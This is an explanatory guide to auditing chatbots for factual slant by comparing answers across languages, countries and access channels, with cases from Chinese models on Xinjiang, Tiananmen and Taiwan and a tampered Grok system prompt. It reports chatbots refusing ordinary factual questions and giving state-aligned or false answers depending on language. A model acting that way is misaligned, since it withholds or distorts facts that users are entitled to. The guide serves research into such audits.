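# Checking chatbots for factual slant by comparing languages, countries and access channels

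## What does a consistency check compare?

A chatbot can answer the same factual question differently depending on the language of the question, the country of the user and the route by which the question reaches the model. In a consistency check, an auditor asks one question under two or more of these conditions and compares the answers. Journalists, academics and press-freedom groups have run many such checks on Chinese-developed chatbots, using obvious topics such as the Tiananmen killings of 1989, the status of Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They have tested American and European chatbots the same way. Most of these audits stem from a suspicion that somebody slanted the system on purpose, but comparing answers only measures how they differ between conditions.

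In January 2025, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek in Chinese and English. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, reports its answers to a question about the "reeducation camps" in Xinjiang, the north-western region where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghur Muslims. The Chinese answer called the camps "vocational education and training centers established to maintain stability" and said they had wide support from all ethnic groups. The English answer ran to 677 words and included the terms "mass detention" and "forced assimilation". Two seconds later it disappeared, and a message suggesting another topic replaced it.

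The Chinese and English results differ for two reasons. The model wrote a different account in each language, and then a service filter, which is software outside the model, removed only the English one. An auditor who recorded the text as it appeared would log a party-line answer in Chinese and a detailed one in English. If the auditor instead copied the screen a minute later, the log would show a party-line answer in Chinese and a refusal in English. Either record would be accurate, but the second might lead the auditor to decide that English speakers get less information. Elsewhere in Li's test, the language difference appears without the filtering. On Taiwan's geography, the English answer was plain description and stayed on the screen, while the Chinese one called Taiwan's highest mountain "the highest peak in Eastern China".

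Li mentions no repeat runs, so it helps that the news agency AFP independently saw the same thing. In AFP's test, printed in the Taipei Times (2025), DeepSeek's answer on Xinjiang accurately listed rights groups' allegations, then disappeared after a couple of seconds. The difference between languages persists in newer Chinese models. In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a 2026 test of such models, significant Communist Party framing appeared in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin ones across the ten topics where it was most common.

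### From training text to screen

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a very large set of learned numbers (the weights) that predicts the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. The system writes an answer by repeating that step. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and it picks up most of its facts there. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a study of open models, found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned material in pretraining collections as in the data for later training.

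Slant can enter pretraining through the choice of training text. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite press reports that Chinese companies filter out "problematic" text before training, and that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. Slant can also enter without the developer choosing text for it, because state censorship has already shaped much of the Chinese-language web.

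In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of the answers they want and reward it for producing similar ones. They also teach it what to decline. In China, the law requires some of this work. According to Wall Street Journal reporting in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), the internet regulator requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions and to submit a further 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Party. Post-training alters the weights, so its effects remain when a developer publishes the weights and someone else runs a copy of the model. Ball and Hackemann consider these changes shallower than those made in pretraining, and note that further training can undo them.

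A chatbot's operator usually puts a hidden text, the system prompt, before the user's question, with instructions on role, tone and limits. Changing this text doesn't require retraining the model. On 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began producing statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

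Guidance can also depend on which country is being discussed. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) lists guidance in Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to focus on China's achievements and avoid negative statements. The guidance for Kenya and Belgium was to avoid political topics, while no such prohibition applied to the United States. An outsider would struggle to tell from the answers alone whether such guidance is in a system prompt or in the model's weights.

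Many chatbots also search the web and pass the results to the model along with the question. A question in Mandarin tends to bring back Mandarin pages, so the answers in a bilingual test may draw on different sources. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes an example from an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. NewsGuard asked the chatbot of the French company Mistral whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. In English, the chatbot answered that no credible evidence existed. In Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Search results could produce this difference without anyone at Mistral intending it.

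Service filters come last. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decrypted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chat services, and found blocks on the incoming question, around the web search, and on the answer while it was arriving. Blocks on the answer explain why text vanished in Li's test. The server sends an answer in small pieces as the model produces them, so most of it can already be on the screen by the time the filter reacts. A block on the question is harder to recognise. DeepSeek shows no warning when it blocks a question, and the user cannot distinguish the block from a refusal that the model wrote.

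An auditor can vary the language of the question, the country it is sent from, and the access channel. The channel can be an app, a website, another company's servers, a copy of the model on the auditor's own machine, or the API, which lets software send questions to a model. Each component of the chatbot system responds differently to these changes.

| Component | Can its effect vary by language? | By country? | By access channel? |
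|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Yes; each language brings its own body of text | Not while the weights stay the same | Not while the weights stay the same |
| Post-training | Yes; the training examples may cover one language more than another | Only if the developer makes a national version | Only if the channels run different versions |
| System prompt | Yes, if it contains instructions for particular languages | Yes; the operator can swap it by location | Yes; the app's prompt is usually absent from the API and from a private copy |
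| Web search | Yes; the language of the query affects the sources | Yes; results can depend on location | Yes; some channels have no search |
| Service filter | Yes; word lists work on particular languages | Yes | Yes; a private copy runs without the company's filter |

Testing a chatbot through its API is not the same as testing the bare model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", for some sensitive topics.

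Differences by country often come from local law. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports a plan for a special version for the United Arab Emirates. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there, but it would change where Emirati law prohibits content, and users would be told when that happens. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* promises that local versions may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and that each answer will flag anything it leaves out for legal reasons. Outsiders can test this promise by comparing answers between countries. If OpenAI keeps it, every omission they find should be labelled.

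### Slant, and whether anyone put it there

Factual slant is a systematic tilt in which facts a chatbot states, omits, denies or declines to discuss. Occasional omissions are not enough, since every chatbot makes them. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 models about political figures in six languages. They distinguish "hard censorship" (refusals, error messages, canned denials) from "soft censorship" (leaving out or playing down key elements). A check for factual slant also needs a category for answers that are fluent and seem complete but are false. A chatbot can therefore fail to give a fact by refusing to answer, omitting the fact or stating something false, and a tilt can involve any mixture of these.

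None of this involves motive, but deliberate insertion does. It is a step that a developer takes, voluntarily or under legal duty, to change what the system says on a topic. A refusal set that a regulator demands counts, even if the developer dislikes it. So does choosing a Party newspaper's corpus for its politics. Training on the Chinese web because it is available does not count, even if the resulting answers are much the same. Grok is an awkward case. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that whoever edited the prompt had bypassed the company's review. If that is right, somebody intended the change but the company did not, and Grok's answers alone could not have revealed this.

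Inherited bias is one alternative explanation to insertion. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on text that has already been through state censorship. Views that censors routinely prohibit become less likely in the model's output, and permitted views become more likely. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English from the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Censorship bias may be the reason, since it can affect models whose developers have no stake in the matter.

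General caution might also explain the refusals. Developers train models to avoid risky subjects of every sort, and a massacre may be one of them. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in the AFP test, where the Taipei Times quotes it on avoiding topics that could be "sensitive, controversial or potentially harmful". But a chatbot's explanation of its refusal is only more output from the same system, so the pattern of refusals is better evidence. In the experiments of *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), refusals by Microsoft's Phi-4 depended on how provocative the question was, as one would expect of caution. Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however they were framed, even when asked plainly what happened there.

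The same experiments help test the most innocent explanation, that the model has fewer facts available in one language. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused those on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model had learned the facts, and a model that lacks them doesn't usually respond with a flat refusal. A vaguer or shorter answer in Chinese would be much weaker evidence against this explanation, because a model with limited Chinese sources would produce that too.

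In the Xinjiang example, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the Chinese answer, given the English one. Caution also fits badly, because the Chinese answer made confident claims about public support. That leaves inherited bias and post-training, which we can't tell apart from Li's two answers. The deletion is different because somebody had to install the service filter and decide what it should catch, whereas a model can absorb a slant from its training text without anyone at the company noticing.

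### What a mismatch leaves open, and what a match can hide

Auditors compare answers largely because they can see little else. As Ball and Hackemann point out, the datasets, policies and internals of proprietary models are often not public, and the developer may be outside the jurisdiction of any law that could require their disclosure. A comparison needs no cooperation from the company. It also seems to let the auditor avoid establishing the truth first. If a chatbot gives two incompatible answers to the same question about Xinjiang, for example, at least one must be incomplete or wrong, whatever happened there.

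A difference between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. Treating the English answer as the accurate one works for Xinjiang, but only because there is extensive evidence about the camps from outside the chatbot. It doesn't work as a general rule. In the audit by Lin and Blachez, three of the 11 chatbots repeated pro-China false claims more often in English than in Mandarin. DeepSeek repeated them in 30% of its English answers and 50% of its Mandarin ones. Its language gap (the difference between its results on the same questions in two languages) is therefore 20 points, but that figure doesn't measure how often the English answers were false.

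Matching answers can be more misleading. When Li asked DeepSeek about Tiananmen in both languages, it began a reply each time, then replaced it with the same line about changing the subject. The answers matched but gave no information. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, describes this on a larger scale. The group put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. It found that the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, either refusals or the official line. An audit that counted only disagreements between languages would have passed these systems.

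(This sits oddly with Li's DeepSeek results, where English and Chinese diverged widely. The questions differed and the tests were months apart, and it also matters whether one counts an answer that appears for two seconds. Neither account settles it.)

Both problems were visible in early uses of the method. *Red AI?* (2023) put 533 questions about American and Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in English and Chinese, changing only the language. In early 2024, Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, compared platforms as well as languages. Yu asked four Chinese models, in English and Chinese, to agree or disagree with seven political statements and to answer some open questions. She tested the copies on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and, for three of the four, the company's China-facing service as well.

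Yu tested four models that are now long obsolete. Two of them, Qianwen (an earlier name for Qwen) and Baichuan, changed their answers with the platform and the language. They also sometimes reversed an answer when she repeated a prompt in the same language in a new chat, so some of the apparent effect of language or platform may have been chance. Yu suggested that training data or keyword filters might explain the rest, but had no way to tell which. DeepSeek's answers barely changed and were pro-government both on Hugging Face and on its own website. It was among the most consistent of the four and, in Yu's judgement, the closest to the Party line.

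## How is an audit designed and scored?

Some of the models Yu tested reversed their answers when she asked again, so she could not separate an effect of language from chance. Auditors can deal with this problem by repeating each question. Other problems need different precautions, and auditors have to take most of them before sending the first question.

### Choosing and wording the questions

An audit's questions should come from a source independent of the chatbots being tested. If an auditor builds the audit from questions that DeepSeek has already refused, it will find a high refusal rate however the model behaves on other questions. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from three sources: events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media,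 Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, collected 13,374 news articles, about half by Chinese outlets on the United States and half by American outlets on China. They used software to group the articles by subject, then chose 30 issues concerning each country.

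Pan and Xu's sources mostly cover things the Chinese government has tried to suppress. This makes the test sensitive to censorship, but the results can't be used to estimate how often a model refuses everyday questions about China. Lim and Röttger's issues are closer to what a newspaper reader might ask about, although they picked the final 60 by hand.

The auditor then has to write each question in two languages without changing anything else, which is difficult. Pan and Xu published all their prompts in both languages, and some of the terms are not direct translations. The English list has "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" where the Chinese list has "the June Fourth incident". The "Great Chinese Famine" becomes "the three years of difficulty", an official euphemism. The Chinese version of the question about "Taiwan" uses "Republic of China", the formal name of the state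 on the island, which Beijing does not recognise.

These pairs differ in framing as well as language, and not always in the same direction. "Massacre" makes the Tiananmen question more provocative in English, while "Republic of China" arguably makes the Taiwan question more provocative in Chinese. This has little effect on Pan and Xu's main comparison, which is between models answering identical prompts, but any language gap measured with this list would partly reflect differences in wording.

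An auditor can often replace a loaded name with a date and a place ("What happened around Tiananmen Square on 3 and 4 June 1989?"). Where no neutral term exists, the auditor can ask the question with each term in each language. For example, using both "Taiwan" and "Taiwan region" in both English and Chinese gives four versions. If adding "region" changes the answers in both languages, the term is causing the difference. An auditor who tested only one version per language would have wrongly attributed that difference to the language.

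Auditors usually check a translation by back-translation, which means translating the question into another language and back into English, then comparing the result with the original. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* with 144 invented scenarios in which a government restricts a right. They scored similarity in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Chinese averaged 0.952. Russian averaged 0.922, but its worst scenario scored only 0.144, so a high average doesn't rule out a serious error in a single question.

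Translating a question back into its original language doesn't reveal every error. In one of these scenarios, a hurricane leaves much of the country "without power". The Chinese version uses 权力, which means political authority rather than electricity, but it translates back as "power", which hides the mistake. A bilingual reader would catch this at once, which is a good reason to translate by hand, as Lim and Röttger did.

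### Control questions and reference models

A model might answer Tiananmen questions differently in Chinese only because it is worse at Chinese, or more cautious about violence when writing in it. Control questions measure these effects. A good control resembles the sensitive question in everything except the motive to slant the answer. For Tiananmen, the auditor could ask about the South Korean army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, and for China's famine, about the Bengal famine of 1943. A question about the boiling point of water would not work as a control, because no chatbot is cautious about it.

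Pan and Xu marked 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive, first using their own judgement and then checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each topic. These questions make imperfect controls because some are about Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Hong Kong's national security law, and a Chinese developer has obvious reasons to shape answers on all three. An audit that subtracted the results for these questions would remove some of the slant along with the ordinary caution, so it would tend to underestimate the slant.

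The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, included controls in its audit design. According to Fortune (2026), it tested 10 models from six companies with identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) and five more permissive ones, including Taiwan and Chile. It sent all the prompts from Australia. Because the prompts were the same, a model that tended to refuse political requests in general would have refused them for both groups of countries.

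An audit that tests several companies' models can also use some of them as reference models. Every chatbot may answer differently in Chinese than in other languages, for instance because all developers collect some of the same censored web text, and a reference model helps show how large that shared effect is. Using more than one is better, since any reference model may have its own slant.

### Running the test

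Each question should go into a fresh session. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation along with the new question, so one refusal can make the next more likely. Pan and Xu ran 100 separate conversations and shuffled the order of the questions in each. Shuffling doesn't prevent this carry-over, but it keeps the effect from always falling on the same questions. In manual tests, they also found blocks on whole conversations and on accounts, so an auditor who sends hundreds of sensitive questions from one account may be measuring how the company treats suspicious accounts.

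Repeating each prompt matters because a chatbot's word choice is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is, and auditors can usually change it through the API but not in an app. Lim and Röttger set it to zero and took one answer per prompt. That makes a run easier to reproduce but hides the variety an ordinary user would see. Temperature may have little effect on refusals. In Pan and Xu's data, DeepSeek's refusal rate differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point between temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

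The auditor should log the date and time, the exact model version, the access channel, the country the question came from, the temperature, whether web search was on, and the complete answer, including any error message. The Chinese and English versions should be sent close together, because the effect of an update between them could be mistaken for a difference between languages. Answers can also vanish, as Li's did, which is a reason to save the text twice, once as it arrives and again a minute later.

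### Coding each answer

Before reading any answers, the auditor writes a key listing what a correct answer must contain. Pan and Xu's key requires an answer about Gao Yu to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest. A key for Tiananmen might require an answer to say that the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, but not to give the death toll, because serious sources differ on it. The auditor then marks each answer as complete, a refusal, an omission or a false statement. Some answers will both omit and misstate facts, so the auditor needs a rule for scoring those.

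Noels and colleagues divide censorship into hard and soft, which covers refusals and omissions but not false statements. They also divide refusals into three types, and this division matters more for working out who introduced a slant. An error refusal is a moderation-related error message in place of an answer. A canned refusal is a fixed text repeated word for word in reply to many different questions. Any other refusal is a generated refusal, which the model composes itself.

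Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and canned texts come from moderation rules outside the model, and that generated refusals come from its training. If they are right, sorting refusals into these two types gives an outsider some idea of whether moderation rules or training caused them. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, because training can also teach a model to repeat one stock sentence.

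False statements are the hardest to interpret. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu count such answers as a possible sign of censorship, but warn that a model that lacks the facts may have made something up. Noels and colleagues would exclude this answer. They treat a description of the wrong person as a hallucination (a confident invention), because they think a developer is unlikely to steer a model towards inventing things. In their data, 8.8% of 156,486 answers fell into this group, and 3.3% were refusals. It seems better to keep false statements as a separate category and use the control questions to measure how often the model invents things anyway.

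An auditor without an answer key can use other models' answers as a substitute. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models' answers mentioned, such as an accusation that a politician had committed a particular crime. This scales well because nobody has to write thousands of keys. But it works worst for political figures born in China, where an auditor of Chinese censorship most needs it. The models reached this level of agreement on those figures' crimes in only 9 of 57 cases. The panel was also mostly Western, so it may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models, and the method can't detect a fact that every model leaves out. Models with high omission rates also tended to write shorter answers, which makes their omissions harder to interpret.

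### Keywords, people and LLM judges

Searching for set phrases is the easiest way to find refusals. Pan and Xu looked for the Chinese equivalents of "sorry", "I cannot", "I do not know" and a few others in answers within a 100-character limit. The results agreed with human and LLM evaluations more than 90% of the time, and anyone can inspect the rule and run it again. But it can miss a long, polite refusal, and it counts "I do not know" as a refusal even when the model lacks the information. The same limit also doesn't work across languages, because 100 Chinese characters hold far more than 100 English letters. Pan and Xu avoided this problem by translating the English answers into Chinese first.

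Human raters can notice when a fluent answer leaves out the massacre, which a keyword search can't do, but they often disagree on how to score it. Two graduate students rated 100 answers for Samway and colleagues on a five-point scale from rejection to endorsement. They gave the same score only 56% of the time, but were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Lim and Röttger got better agreement with trained annotators and detailed guidelines. Their annotators sorted answers into six categories, and agreement was 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The tasks differed, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

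In a bilingual audit, if one group codes the Chinese answers and another codes the English ones, any difference in strictness between the groups will look like a language gap. The remedy is to have bilingual coders score the same sample of answers from both languages.

Human coding also becomes impractical at scale. Lim and Röttger collected 144,000 answers from four models, so they used an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' answers. They tested six candidates on 500 answers that people had already coded, and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, was 0.809 in English and 0.802 in Chinese. Choosing the best of six on the same 500 answers slightly inflates its scores. The similar scores in the two languages are reassuring, but they don't rule out errors that skew in opposite directions in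 English and Chinese.

Errors of that kind can create an apparent gap between languages where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 20% of questions in both languages, and the judge catches 95% of the Chinese refusals but only 80% of the English ones. The audit would report refusal rates of 19% in Chinese and 16% in English. If the judge missed the same share in both languages, the audit would understate both rates but show no gap.

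Several recent tests suggest that judges often score unevenly across languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges' average scores for the same content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the language. If an audit finds a gap of that size between Chinese and English answers, the judge's bias might account for all of it.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models matching correct answers in up to 25 languages and measured how consistently the models judged them across languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This average overstates the problem. Every answer was correct, so a good judge should say "correct" almost every time, and the statistic used, Fleiss' kappa, can be low even when judgments mostly agree if one verdict is that common. On one question-answering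 set, GPT-3.5 said "correct" 97.7% of the time and scored 0.14, although any two languages agreed on about 96% of verdicts. Yes-or-no verdicts were generally steadier than grades from 1 to 5, so "Does this answer mention the killings?" is a better question for a judge than "How complete is this answer?"

A judge's consistency doesn't measure its accuracy either. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the basic judge was right 74% of the time on a dataset where its consistency was 0.24, and 59% of the time on one where its consistency was 0.40.

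Researchers often don't check the judge in the languages they use it on. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers. Eight of them did not compare the judge with any reference, and 15 relied on a single family of models. One paper built a judge for five languages, including Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. The review also lists three known biases: judges' ratings depend on the order of the answers, and they favour longer answers and text generated by the judge itself.

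LLM judges can also mistake answers for refusals. When Google's Gemini correctly pointed out that there are two famous people called Michael Collins, Noels and colleagues' judge labelled the answer a refusal. Judges sometimes refuse to rate answers. Claude Sonnet 4, the first judge Samway and colleagues tried, declined to rate more than half of the answers.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge can compare two answers directly instead of grading them one at a time. *Model Audit*, an online follow-up to a study by Waight and colleagues, does this with 828 political prompts about six countries. Each model answers every prompt in English and Chinese. Google Translate then translates each answer into the other language, so that judges can compare the pair in one language. Six LLM judges see the two answers in shuffled order and pick the one that reflects more positively on the leader, country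 or institution in question. A score of 0.5 means that the judges pick neither language's answers more often.

Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, a judge's preference for its own writing should largely cancel out. The judge compares each pair twice, once in English with the Chinese answer translated, and once in Chinese with the English answer translated. If the same answer wins both times, clumsy translation probably isn't the reason.

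Translation still loses information. A translator may shorten "Taiwan region" to "Taiwan" or replace an official euphemism with a blunter word, removing the wording the auditor was looking for. Samway and colleagues tested the overall effect by having a judge score answers both in the original language and in English translation. The scores were similar for widely used languages, but in Zulu, translation moved them towards the extremes and towards endorsing restrictions on rights. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that GPT-4o's bias concerning machine-translated text was minimal in languages with plenty of training data and much larger in those with little. Translation is therefore a serious concern for an audit in Uyghur or Tibetan, though its effects are tolerable for one in Mandarin and English.

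An auditor can test a judge directly by giving it the same answer in two languages. The judge should rate the two versions equally. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) formalizes this test for English and Chinese, using 419 items.

Even a perfect judge of pairs would measure only the difference in favourability between two answers, not whether either is true. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.59 on China in *Model Audit*. Its English answers were already strongly pro-China, so the Chinese ones had little room to go further. Checking each answer against a factual answer key, rather than against the other answer, would have revealed this slant.

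### What to do with refusals

In the original study behind *Model Audit*, the judge evaluated refusals like any other answer, and they usually lost to proper answers. The online version drops every prompt that the model refused in either language. This choice matters because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused more than 20% of the prompts in at least one language.

The way an audit handles refusals can greatly change its result. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about China and refuses 40 in Chinese, including 10 that it also refuses in English. It answers the other 60 in both languages, and the Chinese answer is more favourable to Beijing in 45 of them. If the audit excludes refusals, Chinese scores 75%, a strong tilt. If it counts them, Chinese gets no points for the 30 questions answered only in English and half a point for each of the 10 refused in both languages. Chinese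 then scores 50 out of 100, which indicates no tilt.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 75% describes what users read on only the 60 questions that were mild enough to be answered in both languages. The 50% combines favourability with non-answers, so it is hard to interpret.

Omission rates raise the same difficulty, because only answered questions can be checked for missing facts. Suppose the key fact is missing from 12 of the 60 Chinese answers and 18 of the 90 English ones. The omission rate is then 20% of answers in both languages. As a share of all 100 questions in each language, however, it is 12% in Chinese and 18% in English, which makes the Chinese version look more forthcoming only because it refused more often. Auditors should publish the full counts so that readers can calculate the rates both ways.

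### From refusal rates to a finding

In another invented example, an auditor asks one model and a reference model sensitive and control questions in both languages, then counts refusals.

| | Refused in Chinese | Refused in English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model, sensitive questions | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Audited model, control questions | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Reference model, sensitive questions | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
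| Reference model, control questions | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

The raw gap is 30 points. The control questions also show a 3-point gap, so three of the 30 points probably have nothing to do with politics. Subtracting them gives the difference-in-differences, (40 − 10) − (8 − 5) = 27 points. The same calculation for the reference model gives (6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 points, and subtracting that from 27 leaves 24.

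Those 24 points are specific to this model, to Chinese and to the sensitive topics. They could come from either a mandated refusal set or inherited censorship bias, and the subtraction doesn't distinguish between the two.

The result also depends on measuring gaps in percentage points. In ratios, the audited model refuses sensitive questions four times as often in Chinese as in English, and the reference model three times as often, which makes the audited model look much less biased by comparison. Percentage points are usually better here because they reflect how many answers users lose, and because a few refusals can greatly change a ratio based on a 2% refusal rate. But the auditor should choose a measure before seeing the results.

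The remaining issue is how far to trust the 30-point gap itself. Suppose the auditor asked 100 sensitive questions 20 times each in each language. That makes 2,000 answers per language, and it is tempting to treat them as 2,000 independent observations. The standard error, which measures how far a result would typically move if someone repeated the audit with fresh questions of the same kind, would then be

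√(0.40 × 0.60 / 2,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points.

This is far too small. If a model always refused the same 40 questions in Chinese, and always refused 10 of those in English, the 19 runs of each question after the first would add no information. Real models vary more, but they still tend to respond similarly each time to a question about Tiananmen.

The correct method treats each question as one observation. For each question, the auditor subtracts the English refusal rate from the Chinese one, which gives 100 gaps with an average of 0.30. If the standard deviation of the gaps (their typical distance from that average) is 0.45, the standard error is 0.45 / √100 = 0.045, or 4.5 points. A standard deviation of 0.45 isn't extreme, since the rigid model above would have one of about 0.46. The 95% range for the average gap is roughly 21 to 39 points, compared with 27 to 33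 from the naive calculation. The 24-point result is even less certain, because the controls and the reference model add their own errors.

In Pan and Xu's study, each model answered 145 questions up to 100 times. They treated the question as the unit of analysis, which gave a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for a difference in refusal rates between two models. It would have been 0.6 points or less if they had counted every answer as a separate observation. Grouping by prompt has a smaller effect in *Model Audit*, where it raises the standard errors by only about 30%.

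The smaller standard error would be defensible if the auditor claimed only that the model treats these 100 questions differently. Most auditors want to know how the model handles Chinese politics in general, and adding questions helps more with that than repeating them. Asking 400 questions five times takes as many queries as asking 100 questions 20 times, but it roughly halves the standard error if the model is fairly steady from one run to the next.

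## How much do answers vary between languages anyway?

Asking more questions measures a language gap more precisely but doesn't show whether the gap is unusual. Chatbots give different answers in different languages even on subjects that nobody has a reason to hide, so an auditor who finds a 30-point gap on Chinese politics needs to know roughly how large the gap would be on neutral facts.

### Why a model can know a fact in only one language

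*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. This fact is well known on the German-language web and hardly mentioned elsewhere, so a model trained on the web may name him when asked in German and invent somebody when asked in Japanese.

Uneven training text only partly explains why answers vary. A model may fail to use a fact it learned from German text when it answers in Japanese, even though it uses the same weights for every language. It learned the fact by predicting German words from other German words, and the Japanese question contains none of them. The answer may also be a name that the model has rarely seen in Japanese script. In languages with little training text, the model may misread the question. This explanation is rough because researchers still don't understand well how models store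 facts.

Goldman and colleagues measured the effect with Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They produced 384 questions from these articles and asked eight models each question in all 12 languages, without web access. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in the article's language, they also answered it correctly in other languages about two thirds of the time. For Olmo 2 7B, a small open model, the figure was 17%.

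Facts generally transferred much better between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly answered in Indonesian every question it had answered correctly in German, an unrelated language that uses the same alphabet. Of the questions it answered correctly in Portuguese, it got only 23.5% right in Japanese. Both results are imprecise because each comes from fewer than 30 questions.

Goldman and colleagues also tried giving hints to a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Naming the language the fact came from raised its transfer score from 62% to 70%. Including the original article in the prompt, in its original language, raised the score to 96%. The model evidently handled the languages well enough, and when it failed, it was usually because it didn't retrieve the fact from its weights.

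### How large the gap is on ordinary facts

*ECLeKTic* is a hard test because it uses facts that are obscure outside one language. Most facts about Chinese politics aren't that obscure, so facts documented in many languages make a better comparison. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza introduced RankC, an early measure for such comparisons, in 2023. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model ranks factual statements consistently across languages.

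Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had models write out their answers instead. They tested models including GPT-4o, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast on facts from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, choosing facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Accuracy was 66.5% in English, 64.4% in French, 39.3% in Japanese and 37.3% in Chinese.

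The gap between English and Chinese is 29 points, about the same as in the invented audit above, and it has nothing to do with censorship of any particular topic. Some of it may come from the choice of questions, because the languages can't all have had the same set. Asking about 2,000 entities in 13 languages would take 26,000 questions, but the study used about 18,000.

Changing the instructions closed much of the gap. Accuracy in Chinese rose from 37.3% to 53.4% when the model reasoned in Chinese before answering, and to 54.3% when it worked through the question in English. The best method sampled 13 lines of reasoning, in languages the model chose, and took a majority vote. It reached 66.6% in Chinese and 77.7% in English, cutting the gap to 11 points. An auditor should therefore record whether a chatbot's reasoning mode was on, and use the same setting for the control questions.

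A model can score well on simple agreement by giving the same wrong answer in both languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids this by taking only the claims that the model judges correctly in English and reporting the share that it also judges correctly in the other language. If Diskind and colleagues' English and Chinese questions had been identical, this share could have been at most 56% (37.3 divided by 66.5).

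Developers can also train for accuracy and consistency separately. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method produced the highest accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but a different method improved consistency the most. The ordinary gap between languages therefore depends on how a developer trained the model, so a figure from one model can't simply be applied to another.

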